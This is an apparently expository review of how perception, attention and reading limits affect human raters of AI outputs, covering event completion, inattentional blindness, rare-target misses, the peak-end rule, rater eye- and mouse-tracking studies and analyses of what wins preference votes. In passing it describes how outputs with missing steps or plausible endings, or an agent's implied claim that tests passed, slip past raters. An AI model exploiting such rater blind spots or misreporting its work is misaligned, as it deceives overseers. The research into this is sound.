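People also fill in events. Strickland and Keil (2011), in *Event completion*, showed 58 adults films, each about 30 seconds long, of actions such as kicking a ball or throwing a card. Half of the films left out the moment of contact or release, which lasted just over a third of a second. One group then saw the ball or card fly off. A second group saw something irrelevant from the same scene, such as a person walking. The third group saw the same footage as the first, but with the segments in reverse order. After each film, participants said whether each of a set of still pictures had appeared in it.

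Of those who had seen the object fly off, 74% wrongly reported having seen the missing moment, compared with 51% in the second group and 47% in the third. The groups were equally accurate on the pictures as a whole, so the first group wasn't just saying yes more often. 78% accepted the contact picture even when it was the first one shown, about one second after the film ended. A repeat with five new films gave lower rates but a similar gap, at 55%, 28% and 27%. Many people accepted the picture without seeing the object fly, so the implied cause accounts for only about 25 of the 74 percentage points.

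These participants didn't know what to look for and may have inferred the contact only when they saw the picture. Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), in *Filling the gap despite full attention*, removed this possibility by telling viewers beforehand that half of the football clips lacked the moment of ball contact. Viewers still reported the missing contact more often when the next shot showed a matching result, such as the ball in flight, whether they answered during the clip or afterwards. Neither a blank white screen nor an unrelated scene after the cut produced the effect. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that people infer the missing moment from its apparent consequence rather than predict it in advance.

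Experience does little to prevent the effect. In *Seeing the unseen?*, Brockhoff, Huff and colleagues (2016) found it in elite football referees, players and novices alike. They lean toward the view that people misperceive the event as it happens, but acknowledge that they have no clear evidence to distinguish this from false remembering. *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations* (2021) reports equal filling-in for familiar and unfamiliar events.

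The position of a gap also affects whether people notice it. In an older experiment that Papenmeier and colleagues describe, viewers tried to spot deletions in films of everyday actions. They noticed longer deletions more often when these fell between two actions, but they noticed few deletions of any length in the middle of an action. A rater who reads that an agent ran the tests and then submitted working code is in a similar position, because the second statement implies that the tests passed. However, the film experiments involved physical events lasting a fraction of a second, and a rater can usually go back and check.

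Memory can shrink a scene as well as extend it. In the late 1980s, Intraub and Richardson found that people remember photographs as showing more of the scene than they did, an error known as boundary extension. Many studies replicated it, but Bainbridge and Baker (2020) found that memory shrinks some scenes and expands others, depending on the image. *The Accuracy and Precision of Memory for Natural Scenes* tested 107 people on outdoor scenes and found no overall bias either way. *Spatial Scene Memories Are Biased Towards a Fixed Amount of Semantic Information* proposes that memory tends to store a constant amount of meaningful content, so sparse scenes grow and crowded ones shrink. The viewer's task may matter as well, since *Object-based attention during scene perception elicits boundary contraction in memory* links shrinking to attention to objects. Boundary extension looked universal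 for thirty years but turned out to depend on the pictures researchers had chosen, which is a reason for caution about applying any of these effects to AI outputs.

### Filtering

People also miss things in full view. Change blindness is the failure to notice a difference between one view and the next. Rensink and colleagues (1997) alternated a photograph with an altered version, with a brief blank between them. People often overlooked large changes, particularly to objects that weren't the centre of interest. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) reviews more extreme cases. Observers often didn't notice two people in a photograph exchanging heads if the change happened during an eye movement. In another study, an experimenter asked passers-by for directions, two people carried a door between them, and a different experimenter took over behind it. Many passers-by kept giving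 directions without noticing. A rater comparing two images in a preference pair also has to detect a difference between views, although the rater can look back when both are on the screen.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something unexpected while attending to something else. In a 1970s experiment by the psychologist Ulric Neisser and a colleague, people watched a film of two teams passing basketballs and pressed a key whenever one particular team made a pass. After about 30 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella walked across the screen. Only six of 28 observers reported her, while people who watched without a task always did.

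Neisser's film laid separate recordings over one another, which made the figures partly transparent. Simons and Chabris tested whether this strange appearance explained the result, and also used a person in a gorilla suit. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* reports that 46% of their observers missed the unexpected event. People were more likely to notice it if it resembled what they were attending to and if their counting task was easier.

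One objection is that people see the intruder and immediately forget. To test this, earlier researchers stopped the umbrella film at different points. About a third of observers reported the woman whether the film ran to the end or stopped just after she left. Only 7% did when it stopped with her halfway across the screen. Simons and Chabris argue that the forgetting would have to be so fast that one could hardly distinguish it from not seeing.

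People may miss what matters even when the task is relevant. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a driving study in which participants looked at road scenes for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. About 10% did not report a child running toward the road, and over half missed an adult or child standing near it.

Professionals make such errors too. Drew and colleagues (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. The last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not see it, and eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at it. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found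 that, when it was large, professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it. The researchers interpret this as a sign of skill, because the analysts had learned to ignore whatever doesn't help them match prints.

This interpretation makes sense for gorillas, which radiologists don't need to find. For a rater, it depends on whether the instructions direct attention to what matters. Someone comparing two answers for tone may miss a made-up number, and skill at judging tone might make this more likely. Telling people what to look for also has limits. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, viewers who were waiting for the gorilla in Simons's sequel to the gorilla film overlooked other unexpected events.

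*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports that people remain sensitive to features of objects they say they didn't notice. In *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, Young (2024) describes this work as evidence that people can have some awareness of an object without knowingly seeing it. A yes-or-no question may therefore understate what people took in. Such sensitivity could help a developer who asks raters specific questions about an output. It would help less if the developer records only a vote, because a faint impression of a fault may not change which option the rater picks.

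People in the gorilla experiments face one unexpected object, but raters judge hundreds of outputs and know that some contain errors. Research on rare targets is closer to their situation. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching for a known target miss it far more often when it seldom appears. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most one search in ten. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. Real targets can be much rarer than those in most laboratory tasks. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

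Bayes' rule gives one reason to expect this. Suppose a smudge on a scan is nine times as likely if a target is present as if it isn't. If half of all scans contain a target, a scan with this smudge has a 90% chance of containing one. If only one scan in 100 contains a target, the chance is about 8%, and a searcher who wants to be right as often as possible will say no. On this account, people see as well as before but need stronger evidence to report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) meta-analyzed such shifts in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked the attention of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that people miss rare targets mostly when their minds wander.

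The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short runs with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. If raters behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves and its errors become rarer.

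### Summarising

A glance gives people useful information, although the experiments so far may suggest that they see very little. In 2016, Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher argued that people see the few things they pay attention to in detail and take in the rest as a summary, which would explain why the visual world seems rich although they can report so little of it. *Value associations bias ensemble perception* describes an early experiment on such summaries by Ariely, who showed people up to 16 circles of different sizes for half a second. They could judge the average size to within about 4%, but couldn't say whether a particular circle had been in the display.

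Researchers disagree about whether such averages can account for what people experience. *An embarrassment of richnesses* objects that if people experienced only the average, circles of different sizes would all look the same size. *Demystifying visual awareness* proposes that the visual system records many statistics across the field of view, and attributes many failures to limits on how complex a decision people can make. Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception*, found that people's reports of such summaries understate what they perceived. These accounts suggest that a rater sees more than the gorilla experiments imply. A person who glances at a picture may judge its overall colour and layout well, but the missing sixth place is harder to judge because it is a fact about one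 item.

Memory also summarises experiences that unfold over time. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. A related finding, duration neglect, is that the length of the experience hardly affects their judgement. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students film clips, some pleasant (a puppy with a flower, waves on a beach) and some disturbing (an amputation). Each student saw some clips in a version lasting about half a minute and others in one about three times as long. They moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, and rated the whole experience after each clip.

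The overall ratings correlated with the strongest feeling at 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.76 for unpleasant ones, and with the feeling in the last ten seconds at 0.70 and 0.66. Length correlated with the ratings at only 0.13 and 0.25, and these correlations fell almost to zero once the researchers controlled for the peak and the end. Students rated the longer puppy and wave films lower than the short ones, even though they had enjoyed nearly all of the extra footage. The rule worked less well for unpleasant clips, where the end added almost nothing to what the peak predicted.

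Adding a milder ending can make an unpleasant experience seem less bad in memory. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a second trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by one degree. The warmer water still hurt most of them. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one.

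Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, found the same pattern in hospitals. They recorded the pain of 154 patients during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and of 133 patients during lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones. The pain patients remembered correlated strongly with the worst pain they had recorded and with their pain in the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as especially unpleasant.

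Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested the effect of the ending directly in a later trial, *Memories of colonoscopy*. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes before removing it. This made the last minutes less painful (1.7 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.5). Patients who had the gentler ending rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9 for the others, a real but modest difference. Average pain predicted patients' memories better (a correlation of 0.56) than either the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33), which doesn't fit a simple peak-end rule.

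In a meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found that the peak-end effect is large and robust, and stronger than the effects of duration or of how an experience began. However, *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which people's average feeling best predicted how they rated a whole day, and they largely ignored how the day ended. The same paper reports that the peak-end effect weakens over the following weeks, but this matters little for raters, who usually vote straight away.

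Reading a long record of an agent's work is more like doing a demanding mental task than having a colonoscopy. *Mental effort and discomfort* found that the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how much effort people remembered after such a task. But all of these studies asked people how an experience had felt. A rater has to judge how good the work was, and could find the record tedious to read but still judge the work correctly. The weakest part of applying this research to human feedback is the assumption that people remember quality the way they remember pain.

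### From laboratory errors to votes

These experiments support some predictions about the direction of raters' errors. A rater who fills a gap will probably fill it with whatever the surrounding material implies, so an output with a missing step and a plausible ending is likely to look better than it is. Raters are also likely to overlook faults that are rare or that lie outside what their task directs them to, and they may give too much weight to how a long piece of work ends. A rater who expects an agent to fail may assume the missing step went wrong, like the suspicious raters in the formal models.

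How large these errors are in preference data is a separate question, because a vote compares two outputs. If the rater misses the same fault in both, the vote is the same as if the rater had noticed it in both. Errors affect training when only one output has the fault, or when both have it but it is harder to see in one.

For example, suppose two answers are identical except for a fault that lowers the value of one by 2 units, and the rater follows the standard choice rule with β = 1. A rater who always notices the fault picks the better answer 88% of the time. A rater who misses it 40% of the time, as people can with rare targets, picks the better answer only about 73% of the time, because they choose at random whenever they miss it. A developer who inverts the sigmoid would then conclude that the fault lowers the answer's value by 1 unit, half the true amount. With a miss rate of 4%, the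 estimate would be about 1.9 units, which is close enough that the error would hardly matter. Raters can reread and zoom in, which should lower the miss rate, but they may also hurry through hundreds of similar items, which should raise it. Only studies of people rating real AI outputs can show which rate is more realistic.

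## How people read, and recordings of raters reading AI answers

Raters comparing two written answers usually have every word in front of them, so most of what they miss, they miss while reading. Three research groups have recorded where raters look, or point the mouse, as they judge answers from language models. In the two recordings with word counts, raters gave about half the words no direct attention. How much this matters depends on how much people understand from words they skip and how often they misread words they look at. Psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly with single sentences.

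### Skipping and misreading

A reader's eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, a pause psychologists call a fixation, and then jump to the next. Vision is sharp only in a small area around that spot. *Eye movements in reading and information processing* (Rayner, 1998), a review of twenty years of research, treats these movements as a moment-by-moment record of what the reader's mind is doing.

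Readers normally skip many words. *Eye Movements in Reading*, a set of university course notes, explains that they skip function words such as "the" more often than nouns and verbs. This usually doesn't hurt their understanding, because they can recognise a short word from the corner of the eye or guess it from the sentence. But "not" is also a short word, and missing it can reverse a sentence's meaning. According to the same notes, people trained in speed reading skip more, making far fewer fixations, and understand substantially less.

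People can look at a word and still misread it. In *You That Read Wrong Again! A Transposed-Word Effect in Grammaticality Judgments*, Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2018) showed French speakers five-word sequences and asked them to decide quickly whether each was grammatical. Some sequences were correct sentences with two words swapped, as in "The white was cat big". Others had the same swap, but undoing it didn't produce a correct sentence, as in "The white was cat slowly". The 57 people in the laboratory wrongly accepted about 16% of the repairable sequences, and the 94 people online accepted about 12%. The error rate for the unrepairable sequences was about 3%.

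The sentences in that experiment appeared all at once, centred on the point where people were already looking, which may have encouraged mistakes. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Using eye tracking to investigate failure to notice word transpositions in reading*, had students read from left to right while a camera tracked their eyes. In their second experiment, 63 students read 180 sentences and answered questions that were mostly about meaning. Sometimes, after a sentence had disappeared, they were asked whether anything had been wrong with it. They missed 14.4% of the swaps. They missed 11% when they had looked directly at both swapped words and 17% when they had skipped at least one, a modest difference. In 37% of the misses, they had looked at both words.

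When students noticed a swap, their eyes slowed down at the point where the sentence went wrong. When they missed it, their eyes moved almost exactly as they did through a correct sentence. So in a recording of a rater, a fixation on an error doesn't show that the rater noticed it, but a slowdown there suggests that something seemed odd. Researchers still disagree about why readers miss swaps. Mirault and colleagues argue that people process several words at once and lose track of their order. Huang and Staub think people recognise words one at a time but don't always fit each word into the sentence immediately. *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading*, a later review, calls the question open.

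People also miss factual errors that they know enough to catch. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the original experiments, which Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be faulty, but participants still answered the faulty questions as if they were sound 52.3% of the time. In a second experiment, participants marked statements true or false, and the sentence about the Ark began with "Moses". The error rate fell to 26.5%. The wording may not explain the whole drop. Buttner (2002) records that participants in the first experiment saw each question on a screen for five seconds, while those in the second worked from a booklet. The first experiment also had only four trick questions.

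The illusion depends on a wrong word that resembles the right one. People also tend to accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said on first stepping onto the moon, although they know he was a jazz musician. They read the name correctly but don't check it against what they know. A rater deciding whether a statement is true does much the same task as the people in the second experiment, so a slightly wrong name in an AI answer would be easy to miss. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, varied how common the errors were and found that people overlooked many of them, and that overlooking them harmed later memory.

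Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002), in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*, proposed that people often understand language only well enough for the task at hand. Some of their evidence came from sentences that readers misinterpret at first. For example, someone reading "While the agent tested the program crashed" will probably first take the program to be what the agent tested. They have to revise this when they reach "crashed", but may go on believing that the agent tested the program. People also make mistakes with simple passive sentences if the meaning is unlikely, as in "The dog was bitten by the man". Ferreira and Patson (2007) compare this style of comprehension to "fast and frugal" rules of thumb for making decisions from little information.

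On this account, how a rater reads should depend on the task. Picking the better of two answers requires less reading than proofreading both, and sometimes an opening sentence is enough to decide.

### Correcting the writer

Some misreadings are sensible guesses about what the writer meant. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, start from the fact that people make slips when they speak and write, and that readers and listeners make slips too. A sensible reader therefore weighs how likely a message is against how easily a slip could have turned it into the words on the page:

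P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(intended → perceived)

The last term is the probability of perceiving this sentence given the intended one, allowing for errors by the writer or the reader. Psychologists call this the noisy-channel model. It uses the same Bayesian reasoning for sentences that theories of perception use for scenes.

*Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Gibson and colleagues tested the model. Participants read sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and were asked whether the daughter had received anything. Taken literally, she had not, but a single missing "to" would explain the odd wording. When a sentence was one small word away from a plausible meaning, people answered according to that meaning between 30% and 50% of the time. They did so less than 10% of the time for "The ball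 kicked the girl", which no single missing or extra word would explain.

Later experiments found that people also tend to correct "The package fell from the floor to the table", where two nouns seem to have traded places. Zhan and colleagues found a similar overall pattern in Mandarin, with more corrections in writing than in speech. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* reports that people's corrections closely follow the slips that speakers make. A language model's errors need not follow the same pattern, so corrections that work well on human slips may work badly on AI text.

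In conversation, this habit helps people understand each other. But a rater who mentally replaces a wrong statement with the right one gives the answer credit for something it doesn't contain.

The following example is invented, including its numbers. An AI answer states that Buzz Aldrin was the first person to walk on the moon. The rater knows that it was Neil Armstrong and, before reading, thinks there is only a 1% chance that the answer will name the wrong astronaut. A quick glance takes in the moon, the word "first" and an astronaut's name. The rater would get this impression 90% of the time if the answer named Armstrong and 30% of the time if it named Aldrin. The probability of an error, as the rater sees it, is now

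(0.01 × 0.3) / (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.3%

The glance has therefore made the rater more confident that the answer is right. Suppose the rater looks carefully instead and gets an impression that is 90% likely if the answer names Aldrin and only 2% likely if it names Armstrong:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 31%

Even now, the rater should think it more likely that they misread the name than that the answer is wrong. A second, equally careful look would raise the probability that the answer is wrong to about 95%, if any misreadings in the two looks were independent. If the rater had started with a 20% chance of an error, one careful look would have raised it to 92%, but a glance would still have lowered it to about 8%. Warning raters that errors are common would therefore do little for those who only glance.

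Gibson and colleagues confirmed two further predictions, which have opposite implications for raters reading AI text. People correct less when implausible messages are common, so raters who are used to reliable models should correct more. People correct more when they expect slips, as listeners do with a foreign accent. Fluent AI text contains few slips of wording, so raters should take it more literally. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger in rating.

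Some psychologists think people in these experiments understand the sentence correctly and go wrong only when they answer the question. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes the dispute as unresolved. It matters for raters because a better question could help a rater who read the sentence correctly, but one who misread it would have to read it again.

### Reading with a mouse

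de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded raters at work on real preference pairs. They took 1,000 pairs from a public collection that Anthropic had used to train a helpful assistant, leaving out the longest. The answers averaged about 136 words. They recruited 300 native English speakers online, each of whom judged ten pairs, so that three people judged every pair. The interface blurred all the text, and raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. The researchers called the resulting dataset PreferRead.

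A word counted as read if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By this measure, raters read 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of the words in the user's prompt. They probably understood more than this, since people don't need to stop on every "a" and "the". The more informative finding is that raters seldom skipped words near the beginning of an answer and skipped more and more toward the end.

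They also skipped more words in the answer they went on to reject, an average of 21.7 compared with 15.6 in the one they chose. (Coverage of 55% would leave about 60 words of an average answer unread, so the two measures evidently count skipping differently.) De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters recognise a weak answer early and stop reading it. Some answers may also have lost because the rater stopped before reaching their best part. The recordings fit both explanations, because raters choose only at the end.

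In 54% of cases, raters went back to something they had already left. They returned to the answer they eventually chose 38% of the time, compared with 25% for the one they rejected. Among those who reread anything, 74% returned last to the answer they chose. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. If so, the check is lopsided, because rereading the chosen answer can reveal its faults but not anything the rater overlooked in the other answer.

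One recorded case shows how hard it is to infer a rater's reasons from their attention. A user asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other went on to discuss the uses of mayonnaise, including the claim that "it's used as a weapon". The rater spent a long time on that phrase and then chose the answer containing it. The recording doesn't show whether they found the claim funny, believed it, or chose the answer for some other reason.

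Raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.25. For a choice between two answers, this means two raters agreed a little over 60% of the time. De Langis and colleagues then compared pairs of raters who agreed with pairs who didn't.

| Measure | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Moves between prompt and answers | 2.42 | 2.56 |
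| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Words read | 58% | 57% |
| Overlap in the words they dwelt on | 16% | 13% |

Raters who agreed were more likely to have reread something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have switched back and forth between the two answers, probably because they found the choice hard. The differences in moves and reading time are small but statistically reliable. The difference in overlap narrowly missed the researchers' threshold, and there was no detectable difference in how many words they had read.

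Having to reveal blurred text with a mouse changes how people read. A reader can normally see the layout of a whole answer and jump to a number or heading that stands out, but the blur mostly prevents this. In a pilot, 20 of 68 participants commented on the mouse tracking. Seven complained, mainly that it slowed them down, while some of those who liked it felt the small window helped them concentrate. The instructions also asked everyone to read both answers carefully. Raters in ordinary work see unblurred text and may be in more of a hurry, so they could skip more or less than these participants did.

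### Reading under an eye tracker

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) left the text visible and used an eye tracker. Their 24 participants all had at least a master's degree. The researchers selected 360 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had written and rated, and took the two most contrasting answers to each. Each participant judged the answers to 30 prompts and could skip up to 15 others that they didn't feel qualified to judge. Participants saw the two answers one at a time, rated each, and then chose between them.

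Participants never fixated 51% of the words, even though the answers averaged only 58 words and the participants were well educated and had time to read. The figure ranged from 48% to 54% across the eight groups of participants. The low coverage in PreferRead is therefore unlikely to be due only to the mouse. Readers also skip words when they aren't rating. In Huang and Staub's experiments, students checking correct sentences fixated both of two neighbouring words less than half of the time.

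Participants spent longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones and fixated on their words more often. The effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Word length probably doesn't explain them, because the preferred answers had slightly longer words, which normally take more time to read. One explanation is that awkward or mistaken passages slow readers down, as swapped words do when readers notice them.

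This seems to conflict with PreferRead, in which raters skipped more of the rejected answers. The designs may explain the difference. PreferRead raters had both answers on the screen and could abandon one as soon as the other looked better, while a participant reading the first of two answers in OASST-ETC had nothing to compare it with and so less reason to give up on it. The two findings could also both be true, because a person can read fewer words of an answer and spend longer on each.

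Two features of the study weaken the link between reading and voting. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took the labels "preferred" and "rejected" from the original collection, so a participant may have liked the answer labeled "rejected". They found similar effects when they looked only at answers on which their participants were unanimous. They also ran the texts through a model that predicts eye movements from wording alone. It also predicted longer reading times for rejected answers, though the difference was smaller and disappeared for the unanimous cases. Part of the effect may therefore come from the wording of the answers rather than from judging them.

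### Mouse and gaze in longer conversations

The most recent of the three studies, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), used newer models and longer exchanges. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, chose topics they wanted to learn about, asked at least three questions about each, and judged the answers. The answers came from models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, shown either one at a time or two side by side. The site used a webcam to estimate where workers were looking, and recorded gaze and mouse position about ten times a second. The final dataset covers 59 workers and 1,336 tasks.

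On average, workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over the text, but moved through long ones more slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. They also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, and their gaze settled on a different part of the text on each side, so they could read the same answer differently depending on where it appeared.

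Workers varied widely in how they read. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer at all. The last group was probably larger before the researchers removed some workers. Of the 83 workers, the researchers flagged 39 because too little of their gaze fell on the answers or because they had viewed too little of the text. They then removed 24 workers after examining the summaries workers wrote of their conversations.

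Chang and colleagues next tried to predict which of two answers a worker would prefer. The workers had chosen topics they didn't know well, and the answers seldom had errors they could spot, so the text gave little indication of which answer they would prefer. Reward models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A simpler statistical model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Mouse data contributed more than gaze data, mostly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer.

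The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all of the data, including the pairs they later tested the model on. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%. Attention still reveals a little about preference.

How far a worker had read into an answer was one of the useful signals. The further they read, the more likely they were to prefer that answer. Chang and colleagues assume that people finish answers they like, but this finding can be interpreted in the same two ways as the skipping in PreferRead.

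They then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and another AI model scored the results from 1 to 10. Predictions based on mouse movements and basic facts about length raised scores by 0.35 points. Predictions based on text raised them by 0.12, and the workers' own votes raised them by 0.11. Adding gaze data made the predictions of votes more accurate but cut the gain to 0.19, which Chang and colleagues attribute to noise in the webcam data. These results suggest that behaviour may contain information that a vote leaves out, including how confident the worker was. But a model trained this way learns to write text that people linger over, and people can linger over a passage because it is confusing.

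### Why agreement doesn't settle whether skipping matters

de Langis and colleagues conclude from their comparison of raters that skimming doesn't necessarily make labels worse. Raters who agreed had read about as much as raters who disagreed. This is what one would expect if skipping were harmless, with people stopping once they had seen enough. But it is also what one might see if raters shared a shortcut and all stopped before the same error.

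Suppose one of two answers has the more attractive opening but a serious fault near the end. Every rater who reaches the fault votes for the other answer, and every rater who stops before it votes for the attractive one. If each rater reaches the fault with probability q, independently of the others, then the chance that two raters disagree is

2q(1 − q)

If q is the share of raters who reach the fault, two raters agree 82% of the time both when q = 0.1 and when q = 0.9, but the share of wrong votes is 90% in the first case and 10% in the second. Agreement is lowest when half of the raters reach the fault.

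The same reasoning explains why the amount of reading might show no overall connection with agreement even if skipping does harm. A careful rater who reads to the end will disagree with the majority on pairs where most raters stop early, but agree with it where most finish, so the effects could cancel out when averaged over many pairs. Most pairs also probably have no decisive fault near the end, so skipping the end of those is harmless.

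Of all the words that either of two raters dwelt on, both dwelt on only about 15%, which is some evidence that raters were not all judging from the same few phrases. But raters tended to skip endings, so most of them would miss a fault at the end of an answer.

None of the three studies checked the answers for errors and then tested whether raters who skipped an error voted differently from those who read it. So we can't tell from the recordings whether raters miss 4% of errors or 40%. Researchers could test this by placing the same error near the beginning of some answers and near the end of others. If raters skip only what they can safely ignore, the error should lose an answer about as many votes in either place. If it loses fewer votes near the end, raters are missing something that would have changed their choice. Chang and colleagues found that attention stays closer to the beginning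 as answers get longer, so the difference in lost votes may be larger for today's long answers than for the short ones in PreferRead and OASST-ETC.

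## Preference data for text: what predicts a vote and how stable votes are

The recordings cover a few hundred people, but developers train reward models on collections of many thousands of votes, usually with no record of what the raters read. Researchers can compare the winning and losing answers in these collections and, where someone judged the same thing twice, check whether the judgement stayed the same.

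### Finding what votes follow

The simplest method is to choose a property, such as politeness, and test whether answers with more of it win more often. This can only find properties the researcher thought to test. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a program to generate the properties.

They first convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match. For each feature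 that remains, they fit

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(a + w × feature + c × length difference)

A positive w means that answers with the feature tend to win. The length term is needed because long answers often win, and without it any feature common in long answers would look popular.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven collections. These are some of the results from five of them, with length held constant:

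| Collection | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
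| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

Raters in different datasets can have opposite preferences. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in which preferences they can reveal, because a vote only reveals a preference about something that differs between the answers being compared. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, whose answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, so its answers differ more in content than PRISM's.

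The features capture a good part of what is predictable about votes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model that read the full text. In one collection, 60% of raters' written explanations also matched at least one feature active in the pair being rated, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

But a feature can predict votes without being what raters care about. In the sustainability result, raters apparently disliked off-topic answers rather than environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, and 75% of the raters in that collection describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn such an association whether or not it is causal, and might then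 penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, before the analysis, so their results provide a lot of evidence about taste but little about whether votes follow correctness.

### Length and formatting in public votes

The largest recent analysis of formatting is *What Wins a Vote?* by Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026). They studied about 137,000 votes on 116 models, cast on Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. They reconstructed the text each visitor could see when voting, and fitted a statistical model in which an answer's chance of winning depends on which chatbot wrote it and how it looks.

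When bold text was the only feature in the model, one standard deviation more of it was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when the model also included headings, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% when it included length and several measures of language as well. Bold, lists and length tend to occur together, so the estimate for each depends on what else is in the model. In the full model, length was associated with 8.3% higher odds, and variety of vocabulary, which had almost no relation to length, with 16.8% higher odds.

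These effects are small for a single vote. When two answers are otherwise evenly matched, 11% higher odds raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. But the effects add up over many votes for a chatbot that formats everything heavily. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

The adjusted rankings agreed slightly less with tests of ability than the original ranking did. The original had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. If formatting merely fooled visitors, one might expect adjusting for it to raise the correlation. The differences could be due to chance, since only 38 models appeared in both lists, but they don't support the idea that the adjustment removes error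 and leaves quality.

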